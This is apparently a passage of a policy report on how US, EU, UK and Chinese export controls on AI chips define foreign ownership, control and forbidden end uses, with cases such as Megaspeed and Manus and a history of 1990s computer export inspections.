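Volvo Cars is incorporated in Sweden and has its headquarters in Gothenburg, but Zhejiang Geely Holding, of Hangzhou, China, owns about four fifths of it. Volvo would therefore count as Swedish under a rule based on incorporation or headquarters, and as Chinese under one based on parent company or majority ownership.

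BIS's AI chip rules consider both a company's headquarters and its ultimate parent, so they cover Tencent and Volvo. They would miss a Singaporean cloud company owned equally by five people in Beijing, because it has no parent company. A rule that only added up Chinese owners' shares would cover that company, but it could miss Tencent if foreigners held most of Tencent's shares.

### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

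The best-known test based on ownership share is the 50 percent rule used in US sanctions. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, keeps a list of the people and companies it has sanctioned, known as blocked persons. A blocked person could otherwise evade sanctions by trading through an unlisted company, so OFAC treats an unlisted company as blocked too if a blocked person owns half or more of it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014) extended the rule to the combined stakes of several blocked persons, so two owners with 25 percent each are enough.

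A seller applies the rule to a chain of companies one company at a time, starting at the top. For each company, the seller adds up the stakes held by blocked persons and by companies the rule already covers. If the total is 50 percent or more, the rule covers that company too, and its entire stake in the next company counts. In an example from OFAC, blocked person X owns 50 percent of A, and A owns 50 percent of B. The rule covers A because of X, and B because of A, even though only 25 percent of B's profits (0.5 × 0.5) would eventually reach X.

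| Who owns what (X and Y are blocked persons) | X's economic share of B | Does the rule cover B? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of B, and Y owns another 25% | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 10% of B and 50% of A, and A owns 40% of B | 30% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of C, and each of them owns half of B | 25% | No |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% | No |

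The rule can thus cover a company in which X has a quarter interest but not one in which X has nearly half. With four layers of 50 percent ownership, it would cover a company in which X's share was about 6 percent. This makes some sense because sanctions target influence more than profit. A person with half the votes in A can at least block decisions by A, and A has the same power over B, whereas a person with 49 percent can be outvoted. That reasoning fails when the other 51 percent belongs to thousands of small shareholders who never vote, or to a relative likely to vote with X.

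OFAC advises caution about a company in which a blocked person has a large minority stake or some other means of control, and warns that it may sanction such a company later. Until it does, Americans can generally deal with the company, as long as they don't deal with the blocked person through it.

### Adding control to the test

The European Union and the United Kingdom count control as well as ownership. In 2024 guidance, the EU lowered its ownership threshold from "more than 50 percent" to "50 percent or more". EU authorities also presume that an asset freeze extends to a company if the listed person can appoint most of its board or otherwise dominate it. A company meets the British test if a listed person holds more than 50 percent of its shares or votes, has the right to appoint or remove most of its board, or can by any means get it to do as they wish. British authorities do not normally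 add up the stakes of unconnected owners. A company with two listed owners holding 30 percent each would therefore meet the American test but might not meet the British one.

A control test covers an owner who cuts their stake to 49 percent but still runs the company. It is harder to apply than an ownership test, because a supplier can count shares but has to judge influence. It can also cover a very wide range of companies. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the English Court of Appeal remarked that, on the wording of the British test, President Putin might count as controlling every company in Russia. The remark did not decide the case, and the government soon issued guidance to limit its effect. Another English judge read the test more narrowly a few weeks after the remark.

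An AI rule based on control would also raise the question of whether state pressure counts as control, since the Chinese state can put pressure on any company in China. If it does count, the rule covers every company there and becomes a location-based restriction.

### What the Affiliates Rule changed

Until September 2025, BIS had no 50 percent rule. An entry on its Entity List covered the listed company and its branches, but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS listed Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, in March 2023. It did not add six of the group's subsidiaries until March 2025, so for two years the Entity List alone did not stop sellers from supplying them.

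The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, adopted the Treasury's method of calculating ownership. From September 29, 2025, any foreign company automatically faced Entity List restrictions if listed parties owned half or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. In one of the bureau's examples, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent. The rule covers C because their stakes total 50 percent, and also covers company D if C owns half of D. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

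BIS explained that listed companies could get around their listing by creating new foreign companies, and that it had often needed to publish further rules to add those companies. An automatic rule covers a new subsidiary from the day its parent founds it.

The rule also moved work from BIS to sellers. Sellers used to be able to check a buyer's name against a government list, but that list was now incomplete, and BIS told them that they had "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties. BIS can penalize a seller who gets the ownership wrong, even in good faith. A seller who knew that a listed company owned part of a buyer, but could not find out how much, had to resolve the question, find a license exception or apply for a license. BIS also described large minority stakes and shared board members as red flags that call for further inquiry. A seller would therefore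 have to look into a listed owner's 49 percent stake, even though the stake would not trigger the restriction.

The rule had less effect on sales of the most powerful AI chips, because BIS already required a license for any buyer with a parent in China, listed or not. It had more effect on goods outside the AI chip rules, such as less advanced chips, factory equipment and software, and on subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside Group D:5.

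The estimates of how many companies the rule reached came largely from firms that sell ownership data and gain customers if the number sounds large. WireScreen (2025), which maps Chinese corporate networks, identified more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. The total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration, so a seller would encounter fewer of them. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the 50 percent line, which suggests that large corporate groups account for most of the total. Kharon, another such firm, had earlier found thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, almost none of which had ever appeared on a government list.

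The case of Shanghai Suochen, a maker of engineering software, supports BIS's concern about subsidiaries. BIS listed the company and one of its subsidiaries for developing software for the Chinese defense industry. Kharon identified several unlisted subsidiaries that had done business for years with military customers, including the Chinese army. It also found subsidiaries in the West, which the rule would also have restricted automatically, whatever they did.

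The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected only about 245 more license applications a year, a small number for a rule that reached thousands of companies. One likely reason is that BIS (2025) generally presumes it will deny applications to supply listed parties, so many sellers would drop the buyer instead of applying. Most wrongly blocked sales would then not appear in the license figures. A subsidiary could ask BIS for an exemption, and BIS expected about 35 such requests a year.

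### China's response and the suspension

On October 9, 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce announced new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains that some foreign-made magnets would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The measures also included a 50 percent rule, under which China would normally deny licenses for subsidiaries owned 50 percent or more by companies on its own control lists. It was the first such rule in Chinese export controls, and Jones Day read it as a direct response to the American one.

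The Chinese government explained the measures in more than one way. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a ministry spokesman linked them to both diversion and the new American rule. In the Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025), the spokesperson called them a normal refinement of China's export controls and separately complained that the Affiliates Rule affected thousands of Chinese companies.

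The United States threatened a 100 percent tariff. After talks in Kuala Lumpur in late October, the two governments agreed to suspend the measures for a year, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Treasury secretary, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced the American suspension in a television interview, according to another law firm, ArentFox Schiff (2025). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on November 10, after the rule had been in force for six weeks. China suspended some of its October measures until November 10, 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025).

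The American rule was due to return automatically after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. China made similar short extensions. It suspended its controls on 16 American entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also extended a suspension of some controls on dual-use (civil and military) goods to January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

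Six weeks is too short to tell whether the Affiliates Rule reduced evasion, but there is more evidence about its diplomatic drawbacks. When BIS lists a company by name, it can point to something the company did. A 50 percent rule adds thousands of companies at once, most of which nobody has accused of anything, and China could copy the design within days. Sellers have a reason to keep collecting ownership data because the rule may return in January.

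### The Justice Department's combination

The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data*, in force since April 2025, combines several tests. It prohibits or restricts transactions that would give "countries of concern", including China and Russia, or "covered persons" access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data, such as genetic, health and location records. The department reasons that those governments could use the data for espionage or blackmail, and that AI helps them exploit it.

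A foreign company is a covered person if it is incorporated or has its principal place of business in a country of concern, or if such countries or other covered persons together own half or more of it. Foreign individuals are covered persons if they live mainly in a country of concern, or work for its government or for a covered company. The department can add others by name if it judges that a country of concern controls or directs them.

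This definition would cover the Singaporean cloud company with five owners in Beijing. The owners are covered persons because of where they live, and together they hold all the shares. If they moved to Singapore, the company could fall outside the definition, because the test depends on residence, not citizenship.

| Rule | Share that counts | Adds up several owners? | Control without a majority |
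|---|---|---|---|
| OFAC sanctions | 50% or more | Yes | Usually a reason for caution only |
| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more | Yes | A red flag |
| EU sanctions | 50% or more | Yes | Counts |
| UK sanctions | More than 50% | Not normally | Counts |
| Justice Department data rule | 50% or more | Yes | Counts if the department names the company |
| BIS AI chip rules | None stated; headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | No | Not a separate ground |

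The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) borrowed from the sanctions approach again in its November 2026 rule on rented computing. The license requirement depends on headquarters and ultimate parent, but BIS also tells data centers and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

### Shares just under the line

When a law sets a fixed ownership percentage, owners know how much they have to sell. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The law counted a stake of 20 percent or more as foreign control. In January 2026 the business passed to a joint venture in which ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. This openly complied with the statute, but ByteDance also licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which gave critics a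 reason to ask whether the size of its stake reflected its influence.

OFAC can require more than a sale of shares when it has sanctioned a company by name. In April 2018 it sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and En+, the energy and aluminum group he controlled. Before OFAC lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019, Deripaska had to cut his stake from about 70 percent to below 45 percent, accept a 35 percent cap on his voting rights, and give independent directors a majority on the board. If only the 50 percent rule had covered En+, he could have taken it outside the rule by selling down to 49 percent.

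Other owners hide their stakes instead of selling them. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million. It found that the firm had knowingly managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian businessman, and taken instructions through his nephew. The investment was in an American company that made sensors for self-driving cars. OFAC noted that the firm's managers had met Kerimov to present the investment, so they knew the money was his even though his name was not on the paperwork. A supplier to the sensor company would not have learned of his stake this way.

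Investment funds can make ownership hard to see even when nobody is being deceptive. A fund's manager normally makes the decisions, while the investors supply the money and often have a contractual right to confidentiality. Suppose a fund with a manager in Luxembourg owns a data center in Malaysia, and a Chinese investor has supplied 60 percent of the fund's money but has no vote. The data center is mostly Chinese-owned if ownership is measured by economic share, but not Chinese-owned at all if it is measured by voting rights. A company selling chips to the data center may know only the fund's name.

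### Who checks the owner's identity

International standards call for firms that set up companies for a fee to establish each customer's identity, normally from certified documents. In *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment first published in 2012, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms do this. The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

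The researchers randomly varied the emails. In the basic version, the sender came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the sender came from a country with serious corruption and worked in government procurement, or had a background that should have suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Some senders offered to pay extra for confidentiality, and some mentioned the international standards.

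In 48 percent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they did not ask for any. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the standards did not make firms more likely to follow them, and signs of corruption made little difference.

The experiment is about fifteen years old and measured what firms wrote in emails. Some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. Even so, it suggests that sellers should not trust a company more because it is registered in Delaware rather than the Cayman Islands, and that a private firm that earns a fee from each customer may do little to screen them.

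Chip sellers can seldom rely on government registers of beneficial owners to fill the gap. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small American companies report their owners to the Treasury for a database closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. That cut the number of companies that must report from tens of millions to about 12,000, all of them foreign companies registered to do business in the country. A Florida company such as Janford Realtor, the buyer on paper in one of the smuggling cases, no longer has to tell the Treasury who owns it.

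A 2018 EU directive gave member states until January 2020 to open their registers of companies' beneficial owners to the public, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unlimited access violated privacy. A 2024 directive requires member states to give access by July 2026 to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and anti-corruption groups. Britain still has a free public register of people who own more than 25 percent of a company, and began requiring them to verify their identity in November 2025. Singapore makes companies record who controls them, but only the authorities can see the central register. A supplier in California can therefore find out who a Singaporean company's shareholders are, but not whom they may be acting for.

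### Megaspeed

That limitation matters for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company to which prosecutors have tied some of the Supermicro defendants' orders. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), business filings show that it started in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. It separated that year from 7Road, a Chinese video game company. Swiftdata, a Singaporean company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed. The filings list the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies.

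Megaspeed and its immediate parent are therefore incorporated in Singapore. Whether Megaspeed's ultimate parent is also Singaporean depends on who owns Swiftdata.

Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Yet its investing activities used less than $1 million in cash in 2024, and it had raised $10 million from financing the year before. The company must have paid for most of the assets in some other way, for example with credit from suppliers or advance payments from customers. Someone who provides billions of dollars on such terms may have more influence over a company than its shareholders do, and a test based on shareholdings would not detect that influence.

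The US government alleges that Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. It began investigating in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

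Those are allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, but it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its authorities also investigated a former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution.

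On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported. The department did not have to prove who ultimately owned the company, because it listed Megaspeed by name.

The listing shows that a 50 percent rule extends restrictions only down the ownership chain. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, the restrictions would automatically cover companies in which Megaspeed owned half or more, but not Swiftdata or another company Swiftdata might found. While the rule is suspended, they do not automatically cover legally distinct subsidiaries either.

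### Manus

Megaspeed's owners are hard to identify, but Manus moved its headquarters publicly. The Chinese startup behind Manus released it in March 2025 as an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, then led a $75 million investment in the startup. Within months the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

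Reuters, in AsiaOne's account of Megaspeed, calls such moves to Singapore "Singapore-wash". The term is a little unfair to companies that really move. A company that only changes its registered address still has its managers, engineers and computers in China. Manus moved its management and cut its Chinese staff, so its headquarters really had moved. A rule based on headquarters has to distinguish between these cases by checking where people work and who makes decisions, which is harder than checking an address.

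The Chinese government continued to assert authority over Manus after the move. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale to Meta complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April China's state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Manus had become a Singaporean company by headquarters, but Beijing could still claim power over technology developed in China and over founders who were Chinese citizens.

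### What a home government can compel

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The case for ownership-based restrictions rests largely on legal powers like this one, which could force a parent company in Beijing to hand over a model that its foreign subsidiary had trained. Checking how the subsidiary used its chips would not reveal the risk, because there would be nothing to find until the government issued the order.

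The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in January 2025, when it upheld the TikTok law. The government's concern that Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to give Americans' data to Beijing was enough, and the government did not have to show that the company had already done so. Anthropic gives much the same reason for refusing to serve companies with majority owners in China.

The argument does not fit every company the rules cover. As worded, the chip rules require Volvo to get a license to put advanced chips in a data center in Sweden, although it has its headquarters there and must obey Swedish law. A carmaker that wants to train driving software is an unlikely route to a military AI model, though there is some risk because Geely could vote out Volvo's directors. If BIS granted the license, Volvo would face delay and uncertainty but not a ban.

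The rules also miss influence that doesn't depend on a large stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Under a 50 percent rule, that stake counts for almost nothing. A government can also pressure foreign companies that have staff, customers or factories in its country. In 2018, to comply with Chinese law, Apple moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to a data center run by a state-backed company. Beijing didn't need shares in Apple for that, but it has less power over Apple's operations outside China than a parent company would.

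If the concern is that a government could compel a company to act, the location of its managers and parent matters more than the nationality of its shareholders. A Dutch investor that owns a fifth of Tencent cannot protect the company from an order in Shenzhen, nor can a Chinese pension fund with shares in an American cloud company make its engineers hand over anything. Counting shares is better suited to the problem OFAC and BIS adopted it for, which is that a company on a restricted list can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS can address part of that problem by adding up ownership stakes, but only if the seller knows who the owners are.

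## End use: forbidden purposes and the problem of checking them

An end-use restriction addresses what governments fear more directly than a rule about location or ownership does. In principle it also blocks the fewest harmless customers, since it denies chips to a missile designer but not to an online shoe shop. In practice, the seller relies mainly on the buyer's word about how the chips will be used.

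### How a rule about purpose works

The regulation names a purpose and requires a license from anyone who supplies an item knowing that the buyer intends it for that purpose. The seller asks the buyer what the item is for, usually in a signed end-user statement. For some licensed exports to China, the seller must also ask the importer to get a statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The seller compares the answers with what else it knows about the buyer. After delivery, American officials may visit to check that the item is there and is being used as stated.

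BIS publishes a list of red flags to help sellers with the comparison. A buyer may be reluctant to discuss the product's use, offer to pay cash for something very expensive, or turn down the installation and training that normally come with it. The product may also not suit the buyer's business, and BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A seller who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. In May 2025 BIS suggested further checks for AI chips. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes one in which the seller finds out whether a data center can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, enough for several thousand H100s, and looks more closely if it can.

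These steps work best against careless sellers and clumsy buyers. They miss buyers who lie consistently and buyers who state their plans truthfully but later change them, though prosecutors can charge a false statement if the truth comes out. BIS can also make the decision for the seller by sending an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that a particular export needs a license because BIS sees an unacceptable risk. It sent such letters to Nvidia and AMD a few weeks before the October 2022 controls.

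### Military and military-intelligence uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, part of the EAR, defines a military end use as building an item into a weapon or other military product on the US control lists, or anything that "supports or contributes to" developing, producing, operating or maintaining such a product. A cluster of chips that simulates the airflow over a new fighter jet has a military end use because it contributes to the jet's development. A cluster that runs an army's payroll may not have one, but the rule can still apply because it also depends on who the user is, and an army is a "military end user". That term covers the armed services, the national police, most government intelligence agencies, and any company whose activities are intended to support military end uses.

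The restrictions on military end uses and end users apply only to certain listed items for China, but to everything under the EAR for Russia and Belarus. BIS publishes the names of some military end users, but the list is not complete for buyers inside China. A seller must still decide whether, for example, a Chinese university with a defense laboratory counts as a military end user. If the seller applies for a license, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

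A stricter rule covers military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires a license for any item under the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it is for such a use or user in China, Russia or several other countries. (The Commerce Department also relied on this provision against Anthropic in June 2026.) The users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed forces, and for China the regulation names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. The use is still defined in terms of military hardware, as developing, running or repairing military products that support one of these organizations. Software that sorts intercepted emails on ordinary computers fits that definition poorly, although selling it directly to the Intelligence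 Bureau would clearly require a license.

Older lists of forbidden purposes also focused on hardware. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Military End-Use Examples for Section 744.17* (2003), written for general-purpose microprocessors, lists cruise missiles, targeting radar, electronic warfare systems and similar equipment. An inspector can open a missile and find the microprocessor, but opening a server doesn't reveal what it was used to train last month.

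### Training a model as an end use

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how these provisions could apply to training AI models. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) says a license may be required when a company supplies advanced chips to a data center operator, when an operator changes the user or use of chips it already has, or when an American provides support or services for the training. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if the companies had broken no rule.

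The statement does not make entirely clear what a supplier has to know. It begins by requiring knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but its descriptions of the three activities mention only knowledge that the training is for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *Trade Compliance Flash*, reads the statement as putting data centers on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for the forbidden uses, which could allow BIS to impute knowledge to them. A cautious data center would then treat every Chinese customer as a possible military one, so the end-use rule would work much like one based on headquarters.

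A general-purpose model may also have no particular end use when its developer trains it. A language model that answers customers' questions in March can summarize intercepted messages in September with little or no retraining. A supplier who asked about its use in March would have received a true answer that was out of date by September. The November 2026 rule on rented computing avoids part of this difficulty by exempting one narrow use, recommender systems, instead of trying to describe every dangerous use.

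### The argument for controlling a whole country

Before October 2022, American controls on chips for China were aimed mainly at military users. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why Washington abandoned this approach. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Direct sales ended, but shell companies bought the banned processors for the university, which used them to build new world-leading supercomputers.

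The argument for country-wide controls has three premises:

1. The same chips serve civilian and military purposes, so a seller can't tell the use from the product.
2. Civilian and military work in China are closely linked, so a civilian buyer may pass on the chips or what it makes with them.
3. American officials can't inspect Chinese users well enough to notice.

If all of this is true, a government that wants to prevent any military use of its chips in another country has to stop selling them to everyone there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology is supposed to be available to the armed forces. CSIS summarized the American position as being that if China would not keep military and civilian uses apart, the United States would no longer try to.

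The first premise is true of the hardware, but some purposes need more chips than others. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchasing records, nearly all of American design. Secret purchases would not appear there, so the real number must be higher. A military laboratory that needs a few dozen chips can probably get them from smugglers under any rule, but country-wide controls should do more to hinder a military project that depends on a very large model.

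The second premise is harder to judge. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials often mistook the strategy's ambitions for its results, and that many Chinese companies had little to do with the military. This weakens the premise as a description of what companies do, but it does less to address the worry that the Chinese state could later compel a company to help, which hardly depends on the company's present ties. The Intel case also suggests that a military buyer doesn't need the cooperation of large civilian companies if anyone else can buy on the market.

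Decades of inspections provide strong evidence for the third premise. But even if all three premises hold, they don't by themselves justify a complete ban. A government might accept some military use in exchange for sales, influence or information about the buyers, or it might limit how many chips go to the country as a whole. It also has to consider the harmless customers a ban would block. The United States tried to separate civilian from military users once before, with scarce machines that were faster than most of the world could buy.

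### The computer controls of the 1990s

In January 1996 the Clinton administration divided the world into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to military buyers there required a license if the computer's speed exceeded 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), while the limit for civilian buyers was 7,000. An American company could therefore sell a 5,000-MTOPS machine without a license to a Chinese telephone company but not to a Chinese missile institute. The company itself had to determine whether the buyer was civilian or military.

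*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that unlicensed computers had gone to China and Russia after the change, 17 of them illegally. In July 1998, a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty over computers it had sold to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and agreed to pay $8.5 million.

Congress had already responded in late 1997 with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sold a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. If any of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. The department also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that American companies exported to tier 3, licensed or not.

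GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) followed 938 notifications over about 13 months. The agencies let 828 sales proceed, objected to 101 and sent back 9 as incomplete. The 101 sales then needed a license. The department approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 applications without a decision, which stopped those sales too. Some buyers had canceled, and some exporters switched to computers just under 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license.

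The review caught suspect buyers that sellers had missed. Nine of the objections concerned customers who had earlier received computers without a license, including Chinese telecommunications and university users that the agencies suspected of military ties. The Commerce Department replied that nine was only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. GAO agreed that the number was small but considered it evidence that the review could identify suspect users. Nobody established how many of the 101 buyers had military plans, so it is unknown how often the review wrongly flagged a buyer.

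The visits went much worse. In the law's first year, companies reported exporting 390 computers that required one, and officials completed 104 visits.

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. Until June 1998 the Chinese government, citing sovereignty, allowed no visits, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. It then agreed to consider requests, but another 82 computers did not qualify because their exporters had not obtained a Chinese end-user certificate, which US regulations did not require until 1999. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes the terms of the agreement in a note. US requests were not binding, a Chinese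 ministry would carry out any inspection, US officials could attend only by invitation, and no visit could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

Officials on a visit recorded the computer's serial number and address, asked who had remote access to it and looked for signs of a military owner. They also considered whether security seemed "overly strict for a commercial facility". All 104 completed visits had a favorable result, meaning an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or exception. On one further visit, not yet complete, officials identified two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user.

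A perfect record mainly shows that the computers were in the right buildings. Johnson told the Senate that such visits did not verify how anyone used a computer. Energy Department officials said the use was easy to conceal. To check it properly, experts would have had to examine the computer's internal data, which would have been expensive and much more intrusive. The government mostly left exporters to monitor users.

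Meanwhile, advances in computing made the thresholds outdated. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and by 2000 military users in China and Russia could buy computers that fast without a license. The threshold for civilian users in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and to 20,000 the following February. The administration said that the faster computers were becoming too common to control, not that they had lost their military value. Buyers could also join ordinary computers into a powerful cluster, and the Commerce Department warned that falling prices would soon make it impossible to visit every machine.

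AI chips are easier for inspectors to visit than those computers were, because developers usually put thousands of chips in one place to train a large model. An official could see 20,000 chips in a single trip, whereas 20,000 computers in the 1990s would have been scattered among thousands of offices. However, it is no easier to find out what the chips are used for than it was with the computers.

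In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips had been used to train. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on, and the owner would keep a record of the training data and code. Inspectors would later take a sample of chips and test whether the recorded training run produced those fingerprints. If the owner claimed to have trained a shopping recommender but had trained a model on satellite images, the fingerprints should not match the record. The scheme needs secure hardware and an owner who agrees to inspections. It would also reveal only how a model was trained, so it could not show that an army had started using a chatbot.

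### Inspections today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now calls these visits end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,840 of them in 73 countries, up from a little over 1,500 in 2023. Only 54 took place before shipment, or about one for every 560 of the roughly 30,500 license applications BIS handled in calendar year 2025. The agencies also review applications on paper, the part of the 1990s system that worked better. But a visit can prevent a sale only if it happens before shipment, and the goods usually can't be recovered afterwards.

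The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) compared the number of checks after shipment with the number of exports to China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
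| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

Over the five years, there were 642 checks for 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. This ratio makes the system look worse than it is, because most of those exports were ordinary goods that nobody needed to inspect. A fairer ratio would count only sensitive shipments, but the audit doesn't report how many there were.

The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open for months or years, and for 23 of them no officer had made the visit. In most of the other 76 cases, officers had done the work but nobody had rated the result and closed the file. For 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, BIS had not put the Chinese parties on its internal watch list, so their next orders got no extra scrutiny. A supervisor partly blamed a computer system that could not send reminders. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the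 audit and accepted both of its recommendations. A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Report Highlights* from an audit of the Russia and Belarus controls described similar weaknesses, including in how BIS picked shipments to check.

*House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of a congressional review of BIS, explains that end-use checks in China need Beijing's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, officers can carry out checks for up to five years after shipment. If a company in China waited seven months before giving its chips to a military laboratory, the period for checks would be over, but the chips would have most of their useful life left.

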